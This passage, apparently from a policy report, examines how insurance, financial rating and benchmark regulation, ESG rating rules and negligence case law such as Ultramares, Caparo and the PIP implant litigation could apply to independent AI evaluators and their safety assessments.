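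Buying insurance to back the promise does not help the evaluator. Ollendorff lost even though its policy from Travelers, a licensed insurer, covered all its losses from stolen watches and it did not charge customers extra for the promise. The licensed insurer has to make the promise instead of the evaluator, and an evaluator that arranges the policy may need authorization as an intermediary.

Harbor, a start-up in San Francisco, may soon test these rules. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor has raised $10 million and wants to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Because Harbor can block an agent's actions, it could argue in New York that failures are partly within its control. That argument would be much weaker in the UK, because the FCA's description of insurance does not mention control.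 Harbor would face less legal risk in both places if a licensed insurer provided the cover instead.

### Policies that depend on an assessment

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. A developer chooses an auditor, such as Schellman, to collect evidence about more than 50 controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and retests the agent every quarter. The developer can then buy insurance that depends on the certificate.

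ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced the first such policy in February 2026. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, based on real failures such as invented answers and attacks that trick an agent with hidden instructions. Insurers use the results as a risk profile. The announcement doesn't give the failure rate, which would be far more useful to a customer than the number of tests.

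Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, whereas an independent body such as UKAS accredits ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. The developer decides which agent to submit, so a buyer has to check that the certificate covers the agent the buyer will use.

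AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. How strong that reply is depends on AIUC's share of each loss. ElevenLabs announced that "leading insurers" offer the insurance. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and future sales, as any other certifier does.

Armilla, a Canadian company, separates these roles more clearly. It is a managing general agent, which selects and prices risks on behalf of insurers. It is also a coverholder, according to *Armilla AI* (Lloyd's), so it can issue policies for insurers in the Lloyd's of London market. Armilla launched its liability policy with one of them, Chaucer, and in early 2026 raised the maximum cover to $25 million per organization (FFNews, *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M*, 2026). According to Browne Jacobson, the policy covers legal claims that arise when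 a model performs below expectations, for instance because the world has changed since its training. This kind of cover needs a good assessment at the start, because it is hard to prove that a model's accuracy fell if nobody measured it when the policy began.

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool and also insures its performance, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

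### The spread of exclusions

Most companies have no policy of this kind. They have relied on ordinary liability policies that did not mention AI and therefore covered it by default. Insurers are now ending this "silent" cover. In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

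More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of large insurers' requests. By September the Verisk exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). These exclusions depend on what caused the harm, so a company with an excellent evaluation could still lose its cover.

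The words "arising out of" will probably cause disputes. If an engineer uses a chatbot while designing a ladder and the ladder breaks, the insurer and the manufacturer might disagree over whether the chatbot or the steel was to blame. John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" from broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Some British insurers are instead explicitly writing AI cover into their policies (Law360, *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*).

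### What an underwriter does with an assessment

An underwriter decides whether to insure a risk, at what price and on what terms. The evaluator's finding about the refund agent gives the underwriter a useful starting point. If the agent handles 500,000 requests a year, an error rate of 0.4 percent means 2,000 improper refunds, which cost $120,000 at $60 each.

The underwriter would probably not insure that loss, because it is almost certain to happen. With a deductible of $150,000 a year, the retailer would bear it. The underwriter would worry more about a fraudster who discovers wording that always gets a refund and posts it online. If 20,000 people used that wording over a weekend, the retailer would lose $1.2 million, and the insurer would have to pay the full limit on a $1 million policy.

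If the underwriter puts the chance of such a weekend at 5 percent a year, the expected claim is $50,000, and the insurer might charge $80,000 to cover its costs and profit as well. The 0.4 percent error rate is almost no help in estimating that 5 percent. A report on how hard it was for skilled attackers to fool the agent would help more, as would evidence that the retailer can shut the agent down quickly. The underwriter could make a shutdown procedure a condition of the policy.

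Suppose the insurer sells the same policy to 200 retailers and collects $16 million. If their agents fail independently, it can expect about ten claims a year, totaling $10 million, and make a profit. If all 200 agents run on the same model and the same wording makes them all fail, the insurer has no claims in most years and $200 million of claims in a bad one. An evaluator who tests only one agent cannot tell the insurer how many of its other customers share the weakness.

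An insurance policy therefore does not show that a system is safe. Insurers cover dangerous things, such as oil tankers, for a high enough premium. They can also exclude the worst harms or cap payouts at a low limit. An insurer with a $25 million limit pays the same for a $25 million accident as for a $1 billion one, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between them. If an AI agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who never complain, the insurer pays nothing.

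### The assessor's own insurance

Evaluators also buy professional indemnity insurance, known in the United States as errors and omissions insurance, which pays the damages they owe if they do their work negligently. The insurer might pay if the refund agent's evaluator mixed up two sets of results, but it would normally owe nothing if the evaluator tested the agent carefully and a fraudster later found a new trick. The policy does not insure the retailer, which would need its own to cover the agent's failures.

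The EU requires most notified bodies to have liability insurance, but licensed professionals do not always have to insure against professional mistakes. New York's licensed home inspectors, for example, must carry general liability insurance but not errors and omissions insurance, according to Working RE's *New York Home Inspector Insurance Requirements*.

The American insurer Berkley has added an "absolute" AI exclusion to its errors and omissions products, as Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe. The exclusion applies to any claim involving the use, development or deployment of AI. An AI evaluator whose policy has that wording might be insured for almost none of its work.

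### Are insurers better judges than auditors?

An auditor normally earns the same fee whether its opinion is right or wrong, while an insurer that misjudges a system has to pay for the mistake. Rune Kvist, a co-founder of AIUC, told Fortune (2025) that regulation is hard to get right and that AI companies are already retreating from their voluntary commitments. Kvist sees insurance as a third way to align incentives that can change as the technology does.

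This argument has some historical support. According to CSIS, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building law. Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash-test ratings have influenced vehicle design for decades. Neither group needed a license to judge buildings or cars, but the insurers behind them had money at stake and could refuse to insure people who ignored the codes or ratings.

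But those insurers had thousands of fires and crashes to study. AI insurers have little loss history, as Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?*, and a model may be obsolete before they have collected enough claims to judge it. CSIS cites a 2025 assessment in which generative AI failed outright on three of nine standard criteria for an insurable risk: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the information available to the insurer. Having more to lose will not by itself make an insurer a better judge of a model than METR if the insurer knows less about the model.

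An insurer with money at stake can also leave the market instead of improving it. CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal", since an insurer that excludes AI has no reason to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Chubb's CEO, Evan Greenberg, is more optimistic and thinks the industry can handle AI as it has handled earlier emerging risks (Hemenway 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). He may well be right about refund agents and mortgage tools, where claims will be frequent enough for insurers to learn from.

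The case for oversight by insurers is much less convincing for catastrophes. Specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million, and OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. The kind of disaster that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act are meant to prevent could cost many times these amounts. Insurers also respond mainly to losses that someone can sue over. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concedes that oversight by insurers struggles with diffuse harms, risks that take years to appear and cases where nobody can establish who caused the damage.

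*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a jointly owned, not-for-profit insurer, as American nuclear operators do. Each developer would then lose money if a rival had an accident, and its engineers would understand the rival's technology. But there are very few frontier developers to share the cost, and they might be reluctant to show each other their models. The paper also considers catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These could bring in much more capital, but they could not replace standards, underwriting or audits.

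CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations so that insurers get reliable information about the systems they cover. Insurers could then compare each organization's findings with later claims, at least for ordinary losses. If insurers charged more for systems approved by an organization that often missed problems, developers would have a reason to avoid lenient organizations.

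## AI assurance, ratings, benchmarks and market infrastructure

Other financial firms, like insurers, act on outside assessments. Lenders read credit ratings, mortgage payments follow published interest rates, and a sale of shares becomes final when a settlement system records it. Governments regulate many of the organizations that produce these ratings, rates and records. AI evaluators currently produce none of them, but traders already bet on a public ranking of AI models, and a bank could write an AI safety score into a loan agreement without asking the evaluator.

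### Clearing, settling and recording trades

Market infrastructure is the set of regulated systems that clear, settle and record financial trades. EU law defines a clearing house, or central counterparty, as a legal person that steps between the two sides of a trade, "becoming the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer". If Bank A sells Bank B a derivative through a clearing house and then fails, the clearing house still owes Bank B its money. A central securities depository runs a system for settling securities trades and provides at least one related service, such as maintaining the top-level securities accounts. A trade repository collects and keeps records of derivatives.

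Settlement has legal effect in itself, unlike an AI evaluator's report, which does not change who owns anything. Under a 1998 EU directive, a liquidator generally cannot reverse a transfer order once it has entered a designated system, even if the sender has become insolvent.

These rules apply to an organization because of the service it offers. An EU clearing house needs authorization before it opens, at least €7.5 million in capital, and enough resources to survive the failure of the two members to which it is most exposed. A trade repository must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), give regulators access to its data and keep its records for at least ten years after a contract ends. American clearing houses register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), depending on what they clear. An AI evaluator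 would need one of these permissions only if it cleared, settled or recorded trades itself.

### Credit ratings

Under the EU's 2009 regulation, a credit rating is "an opinion regarding the creditworthiness" of a borrower or a financial instrument, issued under a defined ranking system such as AAA to D. An organization established in the EU must register with ESMA if it issues ratings professionally and publishes them or distributes them by subscription. ESMA checks applicants before registering them, so registration is effectively a license.

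Registered agencies must keep analysts out of fee negotiations, may not advise the companies they rate, and must test their methods against past results. Investors can sue them over some serious breaches. ESMA can also fine them. It fined Moody's about $2.45 million in July 2026, according to Hodge (2026), *ESMA fines Moody’s $2.45M over misreporting errors*.

In the United States, a credit rating agency may apply to the SEC to become a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" (NRSRO). Agencies without that status can still publish ratings, so it is closer to a designation than a license. The SEC examines every NRSRO each year. Neither the SEC nor ESMA may dictate the content of a rating or the method behind it.

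Credit rating agencies had official recognition when they gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. That recognition may have made things worse, because financial regulations required firms to rely on recognized ratings. In 2010 Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules. A legislature that wrote a particular AI safety score into its rules could create the same dependence with less evidence behind it, because nobody can check safety scores against past catastrophes the way rating agencies check credit ratings against defaults.

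### Benchmarks

A financial benchmark is an index that determines what someone must pay under a financial instrument or contract, or what an instrument is worth. Funds also use benchmarks to track a market or calculate fees. If a €200,000 mortgage charges one percentage point above Euribor, a European interest rate benchmark, and Euribor rises from 2 to 3 percent, the borrower automatically owes about €2,000 more a year.

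Bankers submitted false estimates for LIBOR, once the most important interest rate benchmark, partly to profit from their own trades. The EU responded in 2016 with rules requiring administrators, the organizations that control benchmarks, to manage conflicts of interest, set up an oversight function, control their input data and disclose their methods.

The EU has since exempted most benchmarks from most of these rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/914* (2025) explains that the old rules put a "disproportionate regulatory burden" on administrators of small benchmarks. Since January 1, 2026, the main duties have applied only to critical and significant benchmarks, two kinds of climate benchmark and some commodity benchmarks. A benchmark normally becomes significant when contracts and funds worth €50 billion in the EU use it. Denmark's interbank rate, CIBOR, is above that threshold,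 according to FX News Group's *Danish regulator receives notification of CIBOR as significant benchmark*.

If the administrator of a significant benchmark breaks the rules, regulators can publish a warning. Once it is published, supervised firms may not add new references to the benchmark, according to Clifford Chance's *EU cuts scope of Benchmarks Regulation* (2025).

### When an AI score would cross a line

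The table applies these rules to four uses of an AI score.

| How people use the score | Would the EU's rules on infrastructure, credit ratings or benchmarks apply to its author? | Would the author need US permission? | How certain is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They only read it | No | No | Settled |
| A lender uses it to price a loan to an AI company | No, unless it judges creditworthiness | No | Settled for benchmarks, inference for credit ratings |
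| It determines the payout on a traded note | It is probably a benchmark, but the main duties do not apply below €50 billion | Probably not | The threshold is settled, the rest is inference |
| A prediction market settles on it | Only if the contract is a financial instrument, and then with the same threshold | No, though the exchange does | Settled in the US, inference in the EU |

A score that people only read, such as METR's time horizon, is easy to classify. It is neither a credit rating nor a financial benchmark, because it does not measure creditworthiness and publishing it does not determine any payment. Investors may well read it before buying shares in an AI company, but general influence on investors does not make a measurement a financial benchmark.

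A bank might lend an AI developer $500 million and cut the interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point if an evaluator scores the developer's model above 80 for safety. A score above 80 would then save the developer $1.25 million a year. The score would not be a benchmark under EU law, because the EU's definition of a "financial contract" covers only consumer credit and mortgages, and an ordinary company loan is not a traded instrument. It would very probably not be a credit rating either, since the evaluator gave an opinion about the model's behavior and the bank drew its own conclusion about repayment.

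An evaluator that sold a ranking of developers by how likely a safety failure was to bankrupt them would have to register in the EU as a credit rating agency, even if it called the ranking something else. In 2018 ESMA fined five unregistered Nordic banks for including their own ratings of bond issuers in their research. An appeal board later canceled the fines because the banks had not been negligent, but it agreed that they had issued credit ratings. The EU rules exclude private ratings, so an evaluator could avoid registration by preparing the ranking for one bank, on that bank's order.

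Suppose an investment bank lists a note whose return depends on the average safety score of ten AI models, published monthly. EU law defines an index as a public figure that someone regularly determines, by formula or assessment, from prices or "other values or surveys". AI scores seem to fall under "other values or surveys". If so, listing the note would turn the score into a benchmark, even though the evaluator had done nothing new. The law protects providers who did not know about such a use and could not reasonably have known, but that protection would not cover an evaluator that sold the bank a license to use its score.

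The evaluator would need no authorization for its index below €50 billion. It could ask its national regulator to designate the index as significant, and might do so to improve its reputation, just as an AI auditor might seek designation in California. It would then have to meet all the requirements for significant benchmarks. The UK kept the older and broader EU rules when it left the EU, so the evaluator might need authorization there if the same note were listed in London. The Treasury has proposed narrowing the British rules too.

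The United States has no general licensing law for benchmark administrators, but evaluators who sell scores to investors may be giving investment advice. The Supreme Court decided in 1985 that genuine publishers of impersonal advice do not have to register as investment advisers. This exemption would probably cover a monthly index sent to all subscribers, but it would not cover a report on whether one pension fund should buy Nvidia shares.

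### Markets that settle on a leaderboard

Traders can already bet on AI rankings through Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on the outcome of events. Under its *TOPMODEL* rules, a contract pays $1 if a named model tops the Chatbot Arena leaderboard at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a chosen date. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena site compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into scores much like chess ratings. The contract names LMSYS, the research group that started the leaderboard, as its "source agency", although a company now runs the site.

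The rules use a ranking that puts one model below another only when the gap is statistically clear, so ties for first place are common. The rules break these ties by higher score, then by number of votes, then by earlier release date. Under the usual chess rating formula, a model with a four-point lead would win 50.6 percent of its comparisons with the runner-up, so an all-or-nothing payout can depend on a difference few users would notice.

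Other contracts use other figures:

- Kalshi's *CODINGMODEL* ranks models by their average coding score on LiveBench.ai, a separate set of tests.
- Kalshi's *AISPIKE* uses the Arena scores themselves, which the exchange checks every day.
- Kalshi (2024) filed a contract with the CFTC on the gap in points between OpenAI's best model and Google's.
- Robinhood's *Best AI this week* listed a market for August 2026 in which a contract on Claude cost 98 cents.

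All of these measure popularity or ability. None pays out on a safety evaluation.

In the United States, the CFTC regulates the exchange Kalshi, which may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. That duty falls on Kalshi, and no federal law requires a leaderboard to register when a market uses it. Kalshi put its discussion of the source agency and its own legal duties in confidential appendices to its filing, so outsiders cannot see how it judged the leaderboard's reliability.

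Payouts depend on the platform's rules as well as the leaderboard. Kalshi ignores any revision to the ranking after the contract expires and can review the outcome before it pays. Accrue's market *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolves to "No" if the leaderboard becomes permanently unavailable, whatever the models have achieved.

Two exchanges can also interpret the same event differently. Steptoe's *It's Not on the House* describes contracts on who would perform at the Super Bowl, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics but did not audibly sing. Polymarket counted this as a performance, while Kalshi read its terms more conservatively. Kalshi's market alone had over $47 million in trading volume.

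Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, so its rankings are open to manipulation. Developers can also improve their position without manipulating votes. In 2025, researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before it launched Llama 4. An employee who knew the results of such a test could use them to trade in a prediction market. The rules of Solflare's market *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* bar staff of the source agency, and anyone else with inside information, from trading. These rules apply to traders and do not require the leaderboard to keep its unpublished results secret. Benchmark regulation would require an administrator to control that kind of conflict of interest.

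EU law is less clear. It lists what a derivative may refer to, including climatic variables and official economic statistics, and a leaderboard is not clearly among them. If a contract like Kalshi's is not a financial instrument, national gambling law may apply instead. If it is one and trades on a regulated venue, the leaderboard is probably a benchmark, but one far too small for the main benchmark duties to apply. Accrue's market had a total volume of $95,000, and the EU's threshold is more than half a million times that.

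### How ESG ratings came under supervision

ESG ratings grade companies and investments on environmental, social and governance matters. For years anyone could sell them. A study for the European Commission in 2021 found conflicts of interest, inaccurate methods and a lack of transparency about how providers reached their grades. ESG Today's *FCA Releases New Proposed Rules to Regulate ESG Ratings Providers* reports that 48 percent of users in research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) raised concerns about transparency.

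The EU's answer was the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since July 2, 2026. It defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score on a "rated item", based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system. The name on the product makes no difference. Providers established in the EU need ESMA's authorization, and must:

- publish their methods, models and main assumptions, and review the methods at least once a year;
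- keep records for at least five years that would allow someone to replicate a rating;
- bar analysts from rating a company if they own its shares, or worked for it in the past year in a way that might cause a conflict;
- stay out of consulting, credit ratings and statutory audits, though a sister company may do that work;
- tell a company at least two full working days before its first rating, so that it can point out factual errors.

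The company may check the data but may not influence the method or the result. ESMA may not influence them either, so the EU supervises how a provider behaves but does not decide whether its ratings are right.

Small providers can register instead and have fewer duties for up to three years. ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers* (2026) included 13 of them by August 13, 2026. Larger providers already in business had until November 2 to apply and can continue operating until ESMA decides, according to its *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026), so some of the largest may still be waiting for a decision.

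The UK is moving more slowly. The FCA published its final rules, *PS26/22*, on November 3, 2026. Ratings providers can apply for authorization from June 24, 2027, and will need it from June 29, 2028. The rules apply to ratings likely to influence an investment decision. According to Manifest's *UK SRS Sustainability ESG Ratings Regulation*, the FCA expects £500 million in net benefits by 2035.

Both governments left out a good deal. The EU's rules do not cover:

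- private ratings that the customer will not publish or distribute;
- raw data on ESG matters;
- ratings that exist only for accreditation or certification and are not aimed at investors;
- ratings that a nonprofit publishes for noncommercial purposes, unless it charges users for access or companies for taking part;
- credit ratings, and ESG scores that feed into them.

The British exclusions are similar. Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Regulated Activities) (ESG Ratings) Order 2025* (2025) includes exclusions for certification, private use, public authorities and advice to shareholders on how to vote.

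### Do the ESG rules already cover some AI grades?

The EU's ESG ratings rules may cover some AI ratings. A rated item can be a company, a financial product or a public body. An AI model is none of these, so a safety score for GPT-6 is almost certainly outside the rules. But if a firm gave AI developers such as OpenAI letter grades for their safety governance and respect for human rights, and sold the grades to European banks, it would very probably be selling ESG ratings and would have needed ESMA's permission since July. The main doubt is whether "governance factors", which the Regulation does not define, include how a company controls its models. If the evaluator in the loan example graded the developer as well as the model, the bank might be relying on a regulated rating.

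The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes letter grades for AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The grades are free, so the nonprofit exclusion should apply. The exclusion for certification should also cover ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A commercial evaluator that turns its model tests into a ranking of developers for investors has much more reason to ask ESMA for its view.

### Should AI ratings get the same treatment?

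The best reason to copy the ESG regime is that it does not depend on settled methods, which AI evaluators lack. It regulates conflicts of interest, disclosure and records, and published AI evaluations are weak on disclosure too.

The right of ESG-rated companies to correct factual errors is also worth copying for AI evaluations. Those companies can only correct errors, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI can request or require redactions. An AI version would need an exception allowing redaction of material that could help someone build a weapon, which ESG data rarely includes.

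But rules that do not govern the content of ratings cannot make them accurate. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six ESG raters in 2022 and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.71 between their ratings. Two raters could follow every EU rule and still disagree about whether a company is well run, and investors might trust both more because ESMA supervises them. AI evaluators would have the same problem if they measured different dangers but called them all "safety".

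The exclusions would also exempt much of the most important work, because nonprofits such as METR publish for free and other evaluators report privately to developers. Under rules copied from those for ESG ratings, a start-up would need authorization to sell safety grades to hedge funds, but an evaluator would not need it to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make biological weapons. That scope is reasonable if the aim is to protect investors, but such rules would not substitute for laws like Illinois's.

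Another objection is that regulation takes too long. The UK consulted on regulating ESG ratings in 2023 and will not require rating providers to be authorized until 2028. Most of today's AI tests would probably go out of date over a similar period.

The EU's experience with financial benchmarks suggests a more modest course. It first regulated small and large benchmarks alike, decided that the burden was too heavy for the small ones, and then tied most duties to the amount of money involved. Little money depends on AI scores so far, so a similar threshold would exempt nearly every evaluator today, but the duties would apply if banks began to base the pricing of large loans on safety grades. Meanwhile, ESMA could clarify, without a new law, which grades of AI companies already count as ESG ratings.

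The Commission must evaluate the EU's ESG rating rules by January 2, 2029, including whether they have improved the quality of ratings and whether it was wise not to regulate the content of ratings. There is little evidence on either point yet, because the EU rules are five months old and the British rules have not taken effect.

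## Liability when an assurance report is wrong

A supervisor can fine a ratings provider that breaks the rules, but the fine does not repay customers who lost money by relying on a bad rating, so they usually have to sue. There is almost no case law on AI evaluators yet, so the best guide to their liability is how courts have treated accountants, bankers, surveyors and product certifiers.

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $80,000 to test a tool that recommends drug doses. The evaluator scores the tool's answers against the wrong key and reports 2 dangerous errors in every 1,000 recommendations, when the true figure is 20. A hospital reads the report and buys the tool. One patient receives an overdose before the hospital discovers the problem and spends $3 million replacing the tool. The developer, the hospital and the patient might all sue the evaluator, but on different grounds.

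### The client's claim in contract

The developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract. Anyone who sells a professional service normally has to use reasonable care, even if the contract does not mention it. The developer therefore has to prove that the evaluator was careless, not just that the result was wrong. For example, it is careless to use the wrong answer key, but not to fail to predict a weakness that nobody had heard of.

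A court asks what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done, and for an accountant the auditing standards supply much of the answer. Many disputes over AI evaluations would be harder to decide because evaluators have few agreed methods. A judge might have to choose between expert witnesses who disagree about how hard to attack a model before calling it safe. If the evaluator had promised to follow a named standard, the judge could compare the work with that standard.

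The contract may also limit what the developer can recover. If it caps liability at the $80,000 fee, the developer can recover no more than that, even if it has to refund the hospital millions. The developer would probably recover nothing if it caused the error, for instance by supplying the wrong version of the tool.

### Outsiders who lose money

The hospital has no contract with the evaluator, so it would have to sue for negligence. Courts are wary of negligence claims when the only loss is financial, because thousands of people may read a single report.

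The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet that showed a rubber importer to be worth about $1 million, when it was insolvent. The accountants supplied 32 signed copies and knew the importer would show them to lenders, but not which lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money and sued. New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim because it feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". It allowed a new trial on the fraud claim, since an accountant who certifies accounts without genuinely believing in them may be committing fraud.

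In 1985, in *Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen*, the same court set three conditions for a negligence claim by an outsider:

1. The accountant knew that the client would use the report for a particular purpose.
2. The accountant knew that a particular party intended to rely on it for that purpose.
3. The accountant did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood this reliance.

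The hospital would fail this test if the evaluator knew only that the developer had customers, but it would have a good claim if the evaluator had presented the results to the hospital's doctors before the purchase.

Many other states follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American case law. It covers people who carelessly supply false information in the course of their business or in a transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable to a limited group whom they intend, or know their client intends, to guide in the kind of transaction they had in mind. The evaluator would not need to know the hospital's name if it knew that the developer would send the report to a few hospitals considering the tool. California, where many AI developers are based, adopted this approach to negligent misrepresentation in *Bily v.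 Arthur Young* (1992).

Section 552 probably applies to a nonprofit like METR, even though it takes no payment from Anthropic, because evaluation is METR's regular work. However, a report addressed to the whole world has no limited group of readers. Section 552 also provides that anyone legally required to supply information can be liable to everyone the requirement is meant to protect, so an evaluator that must report under a statute could face many more claimants than one that reports voluntarily.

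English law starts from *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. Easipower's bank replied that the company was good for its ordinary business but gave the reference "without responsibility". Easipower failed, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone with special skill who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case because of the bank's disclaimer.

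*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) restricted investors' claims against auditors. Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a £1.3 million profit. Caparo alleged that the company had actually made a loss. The House of Lords held that a claimant must show that the harm was foreseeable, that the parties' relationship was close enough, and that imposing a duty would be fair, just and reasonable. It rejected Caparo's claim because a statutory audit exists to help shareholders as a body supervise the directors, not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares. An AI evaluator could use the same argument if it wrote its report to help the developer's engineers and the developer later used it as sales material.

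The table shows how a negligence claim would probably fare if the report had no disclaimer.

| Where? | A hospital that the evaluator briefed before the purchase | One of five hospitals that the evaluator knew would receive the report but never dealt with | An investor who found the report online |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Probably succeeds | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |
| States that follow section 552 | Very probably succeeds | Probably succeeds | Almost certainly fails |
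| England | Very probably succeeds | Probably succeeds | Almost certainly fails |

### Outsiders who suffer injuries

The patient may have a better claim than the hospital, because courts allow claims for physical injury more readily than claims for financial loss. In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger hurt in a crash. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval.

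Some safety inspectors owe no such duty. In 1995 the House of Lords ruled on the loss of the *Nicholas H*, a cracked ship that a surveyor had allowed to continue its voyage after temporary repairs. It sank with about $6 million of cargo. The surveyor worked for a classification society, a nonprofit that sets and checks safety standards for ships. The Lords held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty, partly because the threat of lawsuits might make such societies more defensive. METR could make a similar argument, but the case concerned lost property, and a court might well decide differently if someone had died.

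### What disclaimers and non-reliance letters achieve

British auditors commonly state in their reports that they "do not accept or assume responsibility to anyone other than the company" and its members as a body. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales recommended such wording in 2003, after a Scottish judge let a bank pursue a claim against its borrower's auditors. In 2015 the English High Court upheld a similar disclaimer when Barclays sued Grant Thornton over its audits of a hotel group. American accountants often restrict a report on a company's controls to the "information and use" of specified parties, which narrows the group that can claim under section 552.

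These statements work because a reader who was clearly warned not to rely on a report can hardly show that relying on it was reasonable. But under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses only if that is reasonable. A disclaimer might therefore defeat the hospital's claim but not the patient's. It also would not protect an evaluator that lied.

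A non-reliance letter is stronger because the reader signs it. Before seeing the report, the hospital would acknowledge that the evaluator wrote it for the developer and agree not to rely on it or sue the evaluator. In a reliance letter, the evaluator instead accepts a duty to the hospital, usually with liability capped at a fixed amount. A hospital about to spend millions on a tool has good reason to ask for a reliance letter.

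An evaluator can state the limits of an evaluation without disclaiming responsibility for it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence, so readers know how far they can check the findings. This notice would also help METR in court against a reader who ignored it. A blanket disclaimer would protect METR more, but it would fit poorly with its aim of informing the public.

### The breast implant litigation

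The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and the implants' design file. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

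*Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), by Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, describes how PIP switched to the approved silicone before each inspection and showed TÜV only the matching paperwork. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. The reinsurer Gen Re put the number of potential claimants worldwide at more than 400,000 and thought many sued the certifier because PIP had too little insurance. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz* explains that PIP's policy covered only harm in France and its overseas territories, and that the EU's top court upheld this restriction in 2020.

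Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV and argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German judges asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of TÜV. In case C-219/15, it ruled that:

- a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records;
- it must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a device may not comply with the rules;
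- its role is to protect the people who end up using the device;
- national law decides whether those people can claim compensation from it, and the requirement that it carry liability insurance does not create a claim.

Schmitt then lost in Germany. The Bundesgerichtshof held that TÜV had no reason for suspicion before Schmitt's operation in December 2008. A 2001 American warning about PIP concerned saline implants, and TÜV learned of it only in 2011. Schmitt's lawyers also argued that a manufacturer could easily swap the silicone unnoticed. The judges answered that this general danger is not evidence against a particular manufacturer.

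German law became more favorable to patients with the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), in which a health insurer claimed €50,287 for operations on 26 women. The judges rejected its contract claim because PIP had hired TÜV to gain access to the market, not to protect patients. But they held that the rules on notified bodies are partly meant to protect patients, so a body that breaks them can be liable outside contract. They sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether TÜV had broken the rules.

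French courts have been harder on TÜV. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal again found TÜV negligent in 2021. Courts in both countries now accept that a certifier can owe patients a duty, but they have disagreed, mainly about what a careful certifier should have noticed.

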